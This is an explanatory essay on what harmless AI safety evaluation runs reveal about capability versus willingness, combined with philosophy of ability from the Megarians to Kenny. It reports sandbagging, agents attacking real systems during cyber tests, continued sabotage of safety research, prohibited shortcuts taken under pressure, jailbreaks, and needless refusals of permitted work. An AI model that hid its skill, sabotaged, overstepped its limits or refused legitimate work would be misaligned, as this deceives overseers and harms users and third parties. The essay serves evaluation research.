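# Can versus will: inferring what an AI system cannot do from what it does not do

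## What an evaluation shows when a model does no harm

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can or will do something dangerous, such as break into computer networks or help somebody make a weapon. AI companies test their own systems, and outside bodies such as the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research organisation, also test them. In many evaluations, the system does no harm. Either it could not, or it could but did not under the conditions of the test. The difference matters to anyone using this evidence to help decide whether to release a system and what protections to put around it.

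In a hypothetical test, researchers use a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. This one can also type commands into a computer. The researchers instruct it to break into a company's server and copy the customer records. They run the test 300 times, starting afresh each time, and the records never leave the server.

A model may do no harm in an evaluation for several reasons. It may lack the skill, refuse the request, or hide its skill by pretending to try. The test may have withheld something the job required, such as a scanning program or a network connection to the server. Or the model may have had no reason to act, because the request lacked a deadline or a claim of authorisation that would have changed its behaviour. Published evaluations include examples of all five.

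### The five explanations in real tests

The agents (models with tools that let them act) in *RiOSWorld* (2025), a benchmark of risky behaviour on ordinary computers, often lacked skill. When they pursued a risky goal, they failed to reach it 64.59% of the time. Newer agents do better, at least on other tasks. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested five agents that operate a phone, and four of them completed at least 78% of the misuse tasks and almost never refused.

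A model refuses when it openly declines to do what the user asked. Refusal explains a good part of one low score in *SafeArena* (2025), a test of agents that browse the web. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of the harmful tasks and completed fewer of them than the other models did. Refusal also weakens the evidence from the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which placed four models in the role of research assistant at an AI company and found no sabotage. Two of them, Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5, frequently declined to do the safety research at all. A model that declines the work has no opportunity to sabotage it, so the finding for those two rests on fewer scenarios than the evaluation ran.

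Hiding the skill is called sandbagging, which means performing below one's capability on an evaluation while appearing to try. It is harder to catch than refusal. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that an evaluator can recognise underperformance only against the model's true capability, which may be unknown. Its experiment avoided this problem by using a harmless test with questions whose difficulty the researchers could check. They gave the model a motive to do badly by telling it that the test stood in for a dangerous skill and that developers would retrain high scorers.

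A model can do no harm simply because, by luck, it had no opportunity. During AISI tests in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, put a malicious server on the public internet to exploit a known flaw in its target. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the attack failed only because the server was listening on a network port that no real system would query. A count of successful attacks would omit that step. AISI counted actions instead, and found that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, as quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*.

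The effect of a reason to act is clearest in *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025), a benchmark designed to separate willingness from skill. Each scenario offers the model a safe tool and a harmful one that would both finish the job, and the harmful one carries an explicit warning. The safe tool then returns errors, and the benchmark adds pressure in stages, such as a shortage of time or money. Using either tool takes no special expertise, so the choice reflects inclination alone. Models that looked fairly safe without pressure chose the harmful tool far more often under it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 79.0% of cases. A test without the pressure would have missed most of these harmful choices.

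### Two kinds of evaluation

Evaluators ask about skill and inclination with different tests. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) gives the informal version: capabilities are what a system can do, propensities are what it tends to do. Somewhat more exactly, a model's capability is what it would succeed at if its behaviour were directed at the task, and its propensity is how likely it is to attempt a kind of behaviour, given the incentives and cues it meets. (Formal accounts of both exist, and they disagree in places.)

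A capability evaluation estimates the upper limit of what a model can do. Under the working definition in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, it yields a number that the model's score on some measure of risk will not exceed in a particular deployment. To get near the limit, evaluators use elicitation, which means prompting, tools or training that bring out the model's best performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists typical techniques, including prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, and choosing the best of many answers. The gains can equal those from five to twenty times more computing power in training. An evaluator who skips elicitation may therefore mistake a poorly equipped model for a weak one. Evaluators also can't rely on the model's own judgment of what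 it can do. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a study of agents that exploit software flaws, some agents reached a step after declaring it impossible.

A propensity evaluation is meant to measure ordinary behaviour, so its designers try not to push the model towards misbehaving. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) put agents into realistic file systems with logs, policies and working services, and counted how often they took a prohibited shortcut to finish the job. The adjusted figure was 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, is the closest real counterpart to the 300 runs. It had models work as research agents inside an AI company in 297 scenarios, by AISI's count, which varied in the purpose of the research, its method and whether it threatened the model's own continued operation.

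Kirk and colleagues added a second test, which starts the model in the middle of a task where earlier reasoning and actions show an intent to sabotage. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of these cases and Opus 4.7 Preview in none. Both models recognised the sabotage transcripts as tests whenever the researchers asked. This recognition, known as evaluation awareness, makes the results weaker evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use.

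By these standards, the 300 runs are a poor capability evaluation, because nobody tried to get the model's best performance. They are a narrow propensity evaluation, covering one request in one setting.

### Attempt times success

The explanations become easier to handle once the probability of harm is split in two:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

The second factor is the probability that an attempt by the model succeeds. The formula assumes that harm comes only from attempts, which is reasonable for a break-in but less so for accidents. *RiOSWorld*, for example, includes agents that caused a risky outcome without intending to. Where accidents matter, the formula needs another term for harm without an attempt.

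Now compare two models. One is skilled and almost always declines; the other nearly always tries and almost always fails.

| | P(attempt) | P(success given attempt) | P(harm) per run | Attempts expected in 300 runs | Harmful runs expected in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, unwilling | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9% | 3 | 2.7 |
| Incapable, willing | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9% | 270 | 2.7 |

Both products are 0.009, so the two models are equally likely to cause harm in any run, and counting harmful outcomes cannot distinguish them. If the runs are independent, each model has about a 7% chance of causing no harm in all 300. Counting attempts does distinguish them, because one model is expected to make 3 attempts and the other 270.

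Some benchmarks already report the two factors separately. In AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for agents, a second model grades each run against a checklist for the task and gives a harm score between 0 and 1, while another judge reads every message for signs of refusal (*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, 2026). Evaluators can then compute the harm score among runs without a refusal, which roughly measures success given an attempt. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) applies the same split to harmless tasks, on which safety add-ons had lowered the agents' scores. The split suggested that much of the loss came from needless refusals and that the agents could still do the work they accepted.

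A model may try to do something forbidden much more often than it succeeds. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden actions in 82% of cases under one kind of pressure and succeeded in 41%, with attempts and successes measured in separate versions of the test environment. An evaluator who counted only successes would have underestimated the model's inclination by half.

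Sandbagging makes this calculation unreliable, because the formula applies to genuine attempts and observers can see only apparent ones. If a model deliberately fails the break-in 300 times, it can produce 300 transcripts full of plausible commands and errors. Observers would log 300 attempts and no successes, and conclude that the model is willing but incapable. In fact it made no real attempt, and its probability of success if it tried might be 0.9.

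*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives a related formula. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome, and scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The paper multiplies three probabilities: that the system can scheme, that it will scheme if it can, and that an unacceptable outcome follows if it does. It puts ability first because it considers the science of showing that a model has good aims too young to be the main basis of a safety argument.

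### Why it matters which factor is small

Raising the small factor to 0.9 in either row of the table brings the probability of harm to 81%, but the two rows differ in how much work that takes. A capable but unwilling system already has the skill, so a change in its willingness is enough. A user may find a prompt that gets past the refusals. An outsider may retrain the model, or steal its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and use it as they like. Or the model may encounter a situation unlike those in its training. *Thinking about propensity evaluations* illustrates the first route with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, which declined to write harmful text but wrote it after a "jailbreak", a prompt built to defeat refusals.

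A very small change to an evaluation can make a model much more likely to choose a harmful action. When Sehwag and colleagues gave a harmful tool a harmless-sounding name without changing its function or warnings, OpenAI's o4-mini chose it in 59.3% of cases, up from 15.8% under the original name.

GPT-6 Astra is a current example of a system that has the skill for cyberattacks but little inclination to carry them out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On a newer set of flaws, which OpenAI compiled in case the model had seen the old ones in training, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Yet it refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests. In another test, which tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving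 their task, GPT-5.6 Sol made the attempt in 56% of runs and Astra, which clearly had the skill to try, in none.

The unwillingness does not extend to every domain. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) gave models control of a robot arm together with harmful instructions, some stated openly and others planted in emails or vendor updates. No model, including Astra, refused anything. Astra's rate of harmful success rose from 72% at its lowest reasoning-effort setting to 94% at its highest. Because no model refused, the rate depended on skill. The harms were milder than a cyberattack (one task was to write a prohibited slogan), so the two results do not conflict, but a refusal rate measured in one domain is weak evidence of the rate in another.

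A system that is willing but unable to do harm must first acquire the skill. That takes further training, better tools or a newer version, and its developers are usually in a position to notice. Inability is therefore a sturdier protection than unwillingness, though it may not last long. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes a simulated industrial control system that no model had broken into until a new version of Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 tries. A willing model that lacks the skill is also a warning, because it would need only the skill to do the harm.

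### The model and the product

So far, "system" has meant several different things. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the bare model from the model with its instructions and safety filters, and both from the full product with its search tools and other parts. Each behaves differently, but evaluation scores often don't separate them. The paper's analogy is a glass that stays just as fragile inside a protective box and can still break if shaken hard enough.

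Published figures often describe systems configured differently from those the public uses. OpenAI measured Astra's attack skills using special access meant for security professionals, and ran the temptation test without the model's cyber safeguards. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the models in AISI's July tests ran in configurations that customers cannot buy. Testing this way is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it provides little evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter the behaviour.

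The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the 300 requests went to a finished product, in which a separate filter checks each command and stops anything that looks like an attack. The zero would then be good evidence about what a customer can get from the product, at least with requests of that kind, but almost no evidence about what the underlying model can do. A thief who stole the weights would have the model without the filter, and the company's own staff may be using it that way too. To learn about the model's skill, the researchers would have to switch the filter off and run the test again.

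## Whether what never happens is impossible

Suppose the researchers switch the filter off and repeat the 300 runs, and the customer records still never leave the server. One of them writes in the evaluation report, "The model did not copy the records in any run. It therefore cannot copy them." This conclusion does not follow, no matter how many runs they do.

Modal logic, the branch of logic that deals with possibility and necessity, offers a short way to write the step down. Let p stand for "the model copies the records", ¬ for "not" and ◇ for "it is possible that". The researcher has inferred:

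¬p, therefore ¬◇p

The inference from "does not" to "cannot" is invalid because its premise can be true while its conclusion is false. A pianist who spends all of Tuesday at the office does not play that day, but she could have, since she has the skill and a piano at home. The inference from "never does" to "cannot" is invalid for the same reason. A fire extinguisher may hang on a wall for twenty years and be scrapped unused, though it would have put out a fire on any day of the twenty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diodorus Cronus*, an article on a Greek logician who thought otherwise, we could know that a statement is false at every moment and still be unable to tell, on the ordinary notion of possibility, whether it is possible.

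Anyone who accepts the inference must also accept its contrapositive, that whatever is possible is already happening (◇p, therefore p). Some ancient philosophers defended a very similar claim, or at least argued for it.

### The misplaced "cannot"

A different mistake leads to the same false conclusion. The philosopher Norman Swartz illustrates it with his brother Paul, who has one daughter and two sons, in *'The' Modal Fallacy* (1993). If Paul has one daughter and two sons, then he has to have at least one son. He does have one daughter and two sons. It seems to follow that Paul has to have a son, but of course he might have had no children at all. With □ for "necessarily", H for the facts about Paul's family and S for his having a son, the argument is:

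□(H → S), H, therefore □S

The necessity applies to the whole "if ... then" sentence, but the bad argument applies it to the second half alone, which is why logicians call the mistake the modal scope fallacy. The premises establish only S, that Paul has a son.

An evaluation report can contain this fallacy too: "If a model refuses a request, it cannot be carrying that request out. The model refused all 300 requests to copy the records. It therefore cannot copy the records." Both premises may be true, but they show only that the model did not copy the records. The "cannot" in the first premise means that a model can't refuse a request and carry it out at the same time, which places no limit on a model that stops refusing. This version is harder to spot than inferring "cannot" directly from "did not", because it has a true premise containing "cannot", and English puts that word right beside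 the verb, where it seems to describe the model's ability.

Swartz finds the same mistake in reasoning about probability. Suppose that 98% of people with pneumonia recover, but only 23% of those in their eighties and 11% of those with congestive heart failure do. Josephine is in her eighties and has both pneumonia and congestive heart failure. Her chance of recovery cannot be 98%, 23% and 11% at once, so each figure is relative to a description of her, and none is her chance regardless of description. Similarly, a harm rate from an evaluation is relative to the requests, tools and pressures of the test. Renaming a harmful tool, for instance, was enough to change how often o4-mini chose it.

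### Builders who are not building

In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle attributes the inference from "does not" to "cannot" to the Megarians, philosophers associated with Euclides of Megara, a companion of Socrates. On their view, a thing can act only when it is acting, so a builder who stops work cannot build until he starts again.

Aristotle replies by showing what else a Megarian would have to believe, starting with skill. People acquire an art such as building by learning it, and lose it through forgetting, accident or the passage of time. A builder who stops for lunch has not lost the art in any of these ways. Yet a Megarian must hold that he loses it when he stops, and so must explain how he gets it back the moment he resumes.

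Anyone who concludes from a single run that a language model cannot do a task faces the same question. A model may refuse a task in one run and complete it in the next with exactly the same weights. On the Megarian view, it acquired the skill between the two runs without any training.

Aristotle next argues that if a person has sight only while seeing, then anyone who shuts their eyes is blind, and we all go blind many times a day. His last reply is that the Megarian view rules out change. Someone who is sitting is not standing, so on this view they cannot stand. But what cannot happen will not happen, so they will sit forever. A Megarian could answer that the sitter lacks the power to stand now but will have it later, at the moment of standing up. To block that answer, Aristotle needs the further premise that whoever cannot stand now never will, which he does not state. His question about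 the builder does not depend on this premise.

The view is so strange that perhaps nobody held it. Steinkrüger and Duncombe (2024), in *The Megaric Possibility Paradox*, argue that the Megarians put it forward as a puzzle. In their reconstruction, Socrates says that he can move his hand now, but his hand is still. If he moved it now, it would be both moving and not moving, which is impossible, so he cannot move it.

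The obvious answer is that this is another confusion about scope. "His hand is still, and it is possible that it moves" (¬p ∧ ◇p) is consistent, but "It is possible that his hand is both still and moving" (◇(p ∧ ¬p)) is not. Steinkrüger and Duncombe think this answer is too quick, because in ordinary life we judge possibility by holding some of the actual facts fixed. We say that someone 100 miles from an appointment that starts in a few minutes cannot be on time, because we hold the distance and the time fixed. Which facts may we hold fixed, and why not the fact that the hand is still?

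Aristotle's own test for possibility has the same gap. He proposes that a thing can do something if nothing impossible follows from supposing that it does. Suppose that Socrates sits. If we also keep the fact that nobody in the room is sitting, we get a contradiction, so he counts as unable to sit. But if we let every other fact change as needed, anything that does not contradict itself counts as possible, which is far too broad. A useful test has to keep some facts and let others change, and Aristotle's does not specify which.

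Evaluators must choose what to hold fixed whenever they write "cannot". If they fix the weights, the prompt, the tools and even the random numbers that help to pick each word, the program will produce more or less the same run again. They could then truthfully report that nothing else could have happened, but this would be no use to a safety team. The model may be able to do more if they allow other prompts, and more again if they allow further training. "The model cannot copy the records" therefore has no definite meaning until its writer states what stays fixed.

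### Diodorus and the Master Argument

Diodorus Cronus, who died around 284 BCE, gave a more careful version of the idea that nothing is possible except what happens. He defined the possible as what is or will be true. It is possible for a man to be in Corinth if he is there or will be there, but not if he never goes. This definition allows for change, because someone who is sitting can stand as long as they will stand at some point.

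Diodorus's definition also makes possibility depend entirely on later events, whatever the thing itself is like. If a company deletes its model the day after the 300 runs, then by that definition the model could never have copied the records. If the company keeps the model and a thief uses it to copy them a year later, then the model could do so all along, though it was exactly the same on the day of the test. So even Diodorus could not conclude from 300 harmless runs that the harm is impossible. He would have to know that no later run succeeds, which is what the safety team wants to find out.

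Diodorus defended the definition with the Master Argument, which was famous in antiquity. The argument is lost, but a surviving report by the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, in *Discourses* Book 2, Chapter 19, says that three plausible statements conflict, so everyone has to give up one of them. The table lists the statements and adds a reason for believing each.

| Statement | Why one might believe it | Who gave it up |
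|---|---|---|
| Every truth about the past is necessary | What has happened cannot be undone | Cleanthes and Antipater, both Stoics, and Panthoides, a logician |
| The impossible does not follow from the possible | A claim that leads to an impossibility must itself be impossible | Chrysippus, a Stoic |
| Something is possible that neither is nor will be true | The fire extinguisher that nobody ever used | Diodorus |

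Asked which of the statements he kept, Epictetus answered that he did not know.

Modern scholars have tried to work out how Diodorus got from the first two statements to the denial of the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialectical School* (2004) gives a version along lines that the logician Arthur Prior suggested. With a man called Dio as the example, it goes like this:

1. Dio is not in Corinth and never will be. (This is the assumption.)
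2. So at some time in the past it was already the case that Dio would never be in Corinth.
3. Every truth about the past is necessary. So it is impossible that it has always been the case that Dio would be in Corinth at some time.
4. If Dio were in Corinth now, it would always have been the case that he would be there at some time.
5. So "Dio is in Corinth" leads to something impossible, and is therefore impossible itself.

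The argument appears to be valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. One weak point is the move from step 2 to step 3, which relies on the principle that the past is fixed. "Dio went to Athens last month" records an event that nothing can now undo. "It was the case that Dio would never be in Corinth" is grammatically about the past, but its truth depends on what Dio does from now on, and the principle is much less convincing for statements of this kind. Step 4 is also doubtful, because it assumes that whatever happens was always going to happen, and someone who thinks the future is open has no reason to grant that.

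Diodorus need not have believed in fate in the usual sense. In *Diodorus Cronus and the Logic of Time*, Massie points out that Diodorus appealed to neither a divine plan nor a chain of causes, and suggests "actualism" as a better name for his view that possibilities that never come about are nothing.

His pupil Philo disagreed. For Philo, a statement is possible if it is capable of being true by its own nature, whatever the circumstances. A piece of wood at the bottom of the ocean can burn, because wood is the sort of thing that burns and only the water prevents it. Evaluators want to know what a model behind a safety filter would do without the filter, and of the ancient views, Philo's is the closest to that question.

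Philo's account also has problems. The word "prevents" already contains the idea of possibility, so using it to explain the example may be circular. And if "by its own nature" requires only that a statement not contradict itself, as scholars often read him, then even the weakest chatbot can break into any server in the world. An evaluator needs a narrower sense of possibility, and most of the difficulty is in specifying how narrow it should be.

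### From "cannot" to "will not"

The reverse inference is sound:

¬◇p, therefore ¬p

If a model cannot copy the records, it will not copy them, because whatever is true is possible and so whatever is impossible is false. This holds under both Diodorus's and Philo's definitions of possibility, though they agreed on little else about the subject. Inability arguments, which defend a system as safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, depend on this inference from "cannot" to "will not".

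In ordinary speech, "cannot" seems to entail "will not", as the philosopher David Boylan observes in *Abilities and Success* (2019). The longer version of the paper, *Does Success Entail Ability?*, tests this with the sentence "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will", which sounds absurd.

If "cannot" entails "will not", then by the same logic doing something entails being able to do it. Nobody disputes this for plain possibility, but philosophers have argued for fifty years about whether it holds for ability, the sense of "can" we use when we talk about people's skills.

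### Whether one success proves the ability

Anthony Kenny raised the problem in 1976. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once and never again, because he lacks the ability. Kenny himself was never sure how to spell "seize", so he guessed and got it right half the time. He argued that on those occasions he spelled the word correctly even though he could not spell it.

A general ability is a standing skill, such as being good at darts, and it is uncontroversial that a single lucky throw does not establish one. The dispute concerns specific abilities, which are abilities to do a particular thing on a particular occasion. One question is whether a hopeless player who hits the bullseye was able to hit it with that throw.

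Those who answer no think that ability requires control. Boylan describes a darts player who never misses the board but cannot choose where on it the dart lands. Before the throw, she knows that she will hit either the top half or the bottom half. If success entailed ability, it would follow that she can hit the top half or that she can hit the bottom half, and neither seems true. If we divide the board into a million tiny regions, she will certainly hit one of them. It would then follow that there is a particular region she can hit, which is not credible for such a bad player.

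Yet once the dart has landed, it is hard to deny that she was able to hit the spot it landed on. Boylan reconciles these judgments by letting some statements be neither true nor false. Before the throw, nothing settles where the dart will go, so "she can hit the top half" has no definite truth value, even if the dart will land there. Success therefore does not entail ability. But "she cannot hit the top half" is true only if everything she might do would settle that the dart lands elsewhere. In that case she will not hit it, so "cannot" still entails "will not". Once the dart has landed in the top half, the matter is settled, and we may say that she was able to hit it.

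Santorio reaches a similar result in a different way in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*. He suggests that "she is able to hit the bullseye" presupposes that some state of hers, such as her intention to throw, would be enough to cause the hit in suitable conditions. This presupposition fails for a beginner who might get lucky, so it is out of place to say either that she is able to hit the bullseye or that she is unable to.

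*Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern, 2024) makes the strongest case on the other side. Its example is Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. Mandelkern expects most people to say there is a 0.1% chance that she will be able to hit it at three o'clock. If ability required control, the chance would have to be zero, because we are certain that Susie has no control over where the dart goes.

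Mandelkern tests whether people judging Susie's ability to hit the bullseye are really judging whether she will hit it. He supposes that there is only an even chance that she throws at all. The chance that she hits the bullseye then falls to 0.05%, while the chance that she is able to hit it stays at 0.1%. He takes this to favour some form of the old theory that being able to do something means that one would do it if one tried.

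Mandelkern treats Kenny's card example the same way. Alice is about to draw a card at random. Kenny held that she cannot draw a red card and cannot draw a black one, because she doesn't control the colour. Mandelkern replies that each claim, "Alice can draw a red card" and "Alice can draw a black card", has a 50% chance of being true. We are reluctant to assert either because we don't know which is true, not because both are false.

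Mandelkern's evidence is his own intuitions and some informal polling, which is thin support for a claim about what a common word means. He admits that people often reason badly about probability, but notes that "Susie might be able to hit it" also sounds true, a judgment that involves no numbers. Schwarz, another philosopher, thinks "can" has two readings, and an accidental success is enough on only one of them.

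Safety work should use the weaker reading of "can", which doesn't require control. Someone who reserves "can" for reliable, controlled success might well report that the incapable but willing model in the earlier table cannot break in, yet we should expect it to do so two or three times in 300 runs. If "cannot" means only "has no control over whether it succeeds", it no longer entails "will not", and an inability argument built on it fails. An attacker doesn't need control to succeed. With Susie's success rate of one in a thousand, someone who can make 3,000 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

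If the model copies the records off the server in even one run, that proves it can do so in those conditions, even if it was a fluke. Runs in which it doesn't copy them can't prove that it is unable to, however many there are.

### What the failures still count for

300 runs in which a model never copied the records don't prove that it can't, but they can still be good evidence that it can't. A model that can't copy them is certain to produce this result, so the less likely an able model would be to produce it, the stronger the evidence of inability. An able model that tried in every run and usually succeeded when it tried would almost never fail 300 times in a row, so the result all but rules out such a model. One that tried on average once in ten thousand runs would leave the records alone in all 300 runs about 97% of the time, so the result is very weak evidence against it. The result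 is no evidence at all against a model that was sandbagging in every run.

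## What it is to be able to do something

How strongly repeated failures count against an ability depends on what someone with the ability would have done in the same situations. Philosophers disagree about that because they disagree about what an ability is. Most of their theories come from debates about free will or the meaning of "can", and hardly anyone proposed them with testing in mind. But each theory implies a test of whether a person can do something, and each test can go wrong when the person doesn't want to do it.

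The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, substantially revised in 2025) defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. A glass's fragility is a disposition and not an ability, because a glass isn't an agent. People also have powers that are not abilities in this sense, such as the power to understand French, because understanding a sentence is not usually an action. Speaking French is an action, so the power to speak it is an ability.

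### Succeeding if you tried

In 1912 the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore asked whether anybody could ever have done something other than what they did. He pointed out that he could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning, but could not have run two miles in five. He had done neither, yet the two cases were plainly different. He suggested that "I could have" often just means "I would have, if I had chosen".

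Later philosophers mostly replaced choosing with trying, which gives the conditional analysis of ability:

S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to.

This sorts Moore's examples correctly, since he would have walked the mile if he had tried but would not have run the two miles however hard he tried. It also suggests an obvious test of getting the person to try, then watching what happens.

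Austin (1956), in *Ifs and Cans*, criticized Moore's version on grammatical grounds. "I panted if I ran" implies that if I did not pant, I did not run, but it doesn't imply that I panted. "I can if I choose" does imply that I can, whether or not I choose to, and it doesn't imply that if I cannot, I do not choose to. Austin compares it to "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them", where the biscuits are there whether or not you want them. Someone who says "I can if I choose" is likewise claiming the ability outright, and whether they choose to use it is a separate question.

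Austin found it more plausible that "I can" means "I shall succeed if I try", but he rejected that too, in a famous footnote. In his example, he misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. He doesn't mean that he would have holed it if he had tried, because he did try, and missed. Nor does he mean that he would have holed it with less wind or a smoother green, because he is talking about the conditions as they were. For Austin, a human ability is "inherently liable not to produce success, on occasion". Someone with a modern faith in science may insist that something must have caused the miss, so he could not have holed it. Austin thinks this faith conflicts with what people ordinarily mean by "can".

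If Austin is right, failing once despite trying doesn't show that a person lacks the ability. He suggests that further experiments might confirm his belief that he could have holed the putt he missed. Presumably he would repeat the putt many times and hole it nearly every time.

### Skill and opportunity

Defenders of the conditional analysis answer the missed putt example by distinguishing general from specific ability. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racket and a ball has everything she needs to serve, so she has the specific ability. If she is miles from any court and has no racket, she still has the general ability but not the specific one.

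The defender can then say that the conditional analysis is a theory of specific ability only. The golfer lacked the specific ability to hole that putt but kept the general ability to hole putts like it. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, illustrate a problem with this reply using a coin that slips when you try to pick it up. The defender has to say that you lacked the specific ability to pick it up, and has to say the same whenever anybody tries something and fails. This implies that nobody could ever fail at something they were specifically able to do, which is hard to believe.

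A person can keep a general ability while their body or mind temporarily prevents them from using it. Someone may be too drunk to do a handstand, but we don't say that he has lost the general ability to do one. Vihvelin, a philosopher of free will, uses "narrow ability" for what a person's internal make-up allows at a given time, so in her terms the drunk has lost only the narrow ability. Another philosopher, Simon Kittle, adds that general abilities differ in range. One player can serve in any weather on any court, while another can serve only on a good court with no wind and nobody talking. Both have the ability even when they are nowhere near a court, but an examiner who saw the second player only on windy days might well conclude that she couldn't serve.

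Philosophers also disagree about which kind of ability explains the other. On one view, a specific ability is a general ability plus the opportunity to use it, so an examiner should establish the skill and then check the circumstances. On the opposite view, having a general ability is just having the specific one across a certain range of circumstances, so an examiner should sample that range.

Unwillingness doesn't fit neatly into either half of the distinction. Suppose the player at the service line doesn't feel like serving. She has the skill, the racket, the ball and the court, so she has the specific ability by the definition above, but she won't serve. An onlooker who knew nothing about tennis players couldn't tell her from a beginner who was standing there because he didn't know what to do next.

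### The man who could not touch red sweets

The best-known objection to the conditional analysis comes from the philosopher Keith Lehrer in 1968. He imagines being offered a bowl of small red sugar balls when he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. We can consistently suppose that he would have taken one if he had chosen to, since there is nothing wrong with his hands. But his aversion prevents him from choosing to, so he is "utterly unable to touch one". The conditional is therefore true of him even though he lacks the ability.

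Vetter and Jaster call this kind of case an averted attempt, and give two more. Betty is in a coma, but she would raise her arm if she tried, because she could only be trying if she had come out of the coma. A man with a phobia of spiders would touch one if he tried, because he would only try if he were free of the phobia. Both meet the definition, although Betty cannot raise her arm and the man cannot touch a spider.

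The conditional analysis replaces the question "Can he take a sweet?" with "Would he take one if he tried?", which leaves open whether he can try. To avoid this problem, the philosopher Donald Davidson proposed that the "if" clause should not mention anything a person does. In his version, someone can do a thing intentionally if they would do it given desires and beliefs that made it reasonable. But Lehrer's man is as incapable of wanting a red sweet as he is of trying to take one, so Davidson's version also wrongly counts him as able.

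Mandelkern and colleagues proposed a more recent repair in 2017. On their account, a person can do A if some action is practically available to her and she would do A if she tried that action. This handles some cases better. An insomniac may never fall asleep by trying to, but he is able to fall asleep because he would do so if he tried to read a book on tax law. However, the account relies on "practically available", and it doesn't explain why reaching for a red sweet is available to most of us but not to Lehrer's man.

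Suppose two men regularly walk past the bowl. One has Lehrer's aversion and the other prefers the green sweets. Neither ever tries to take a red one, so a test that relies on watching people try gives no evidence about either man. The conditional analysis would class both as able to take a red sweet, and would be wrong about the man with the aversion.

### Which facts stay fixed

Logicians and linguists usually begin elsewhere, with the thought that "she can" means "it is possible that she does". Bare logical possibility is far too generous, so they restrict it:

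S can do A if and only if S does A in at least one possible situation that meets condition C.

Theories of this family differ over C. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) argues that something can happen if its happening is compatible with certain facts, and that the context of the conversation determines which facts those are. For example, an ape can't speak Finnish because of its larynx and nervous system. Lewis can, relative to the facts about his larynx and nervous system. But he has never learned the language, and relative to that further fact he can't speak it. "I can speak Finnish" and "I can't speak Finnish" are both true of him without conflict, because they are relative to different facts.

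Lewis considers a time traveller who goes back to shoot his grandfather before the grandfather has had any children. The time traveller has a good rifle and a clear view, so it seems that he can do it. But the grandfather survived, or there would be no time traveller, so it also seems that he can't shoot him. Lewis answers that the second judgment takes into account how things turned out, which we normally ignore. If we always held the outcome fixed, nobody could do anything except what they actually do, which is the view Aristotle attributed to the Megarians.

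The linguist Angelika Kratzer developed this approach into a general theory of "can", "must" and similar words. For instance, whether Jane can ride her bike depends on whether the conversation is only about her legs and balance or also about the theft of her bike last night. Critics accept this as an account of how we talk but doubt that it explains what an ability is, since Jane's abilities surely don't change with the interests of the people discussing her. A defender of Kratzer can reply that Jane has several properties throughout, and the conversation only determines which of them "can" refers to.

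Lewis's account must hold fixed more than the facts he listed. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, takes Lewis to mean that the action must be logically compatible with the fixed facts, and objects that this would make nearly every action possible. There is no contradiction in an ape with an ordinary ape's larynx speaking Finnish, or in a man speaking Finnish without having learned it. The natural remedy is to hold the laws of nature fixed as well. That may rule out the ape speaking Finnish, but it is less clear that it rules out the man doing so, because no law prevents an untrained person from producing the right sounds by an enormous fluke.

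Kenny (1976), in *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, raised a deeper objection. He started from a question that the logician Georg Henrik von Wright had left open in 1951, whether the logic of ability follows the same formal rules as the logic of possibility. Kenny argued that it doesn't. One rule of possibility, with ◇ as before and ∨ for "or", is:

◇(A ∨ B) → (◇A ∨ ◇B)

If it is possible that one of two things happens, then at least one of them is possible. The darts player who always hits the board but can't choose where seems to break this rule. She is able to hit the top half or the bottom half. If ability is a kind of possibility, there is a permitted situation in which she hits one of them, say the top, and that would make her able to hit the top half. But Kenny's view implies that she is able to hit neither half in particular, so he concludes that ability is not any kind of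 possibility.

A defender can't answer Kenny's objection about "or" by choosing a weaker modal logic, because the rule about "or" holds even in the weakest of the standard systems. A weaker logic would answer his other objection, about lucky successes, because the inference from doing a thing to being able to do it fails in some respectable systems.

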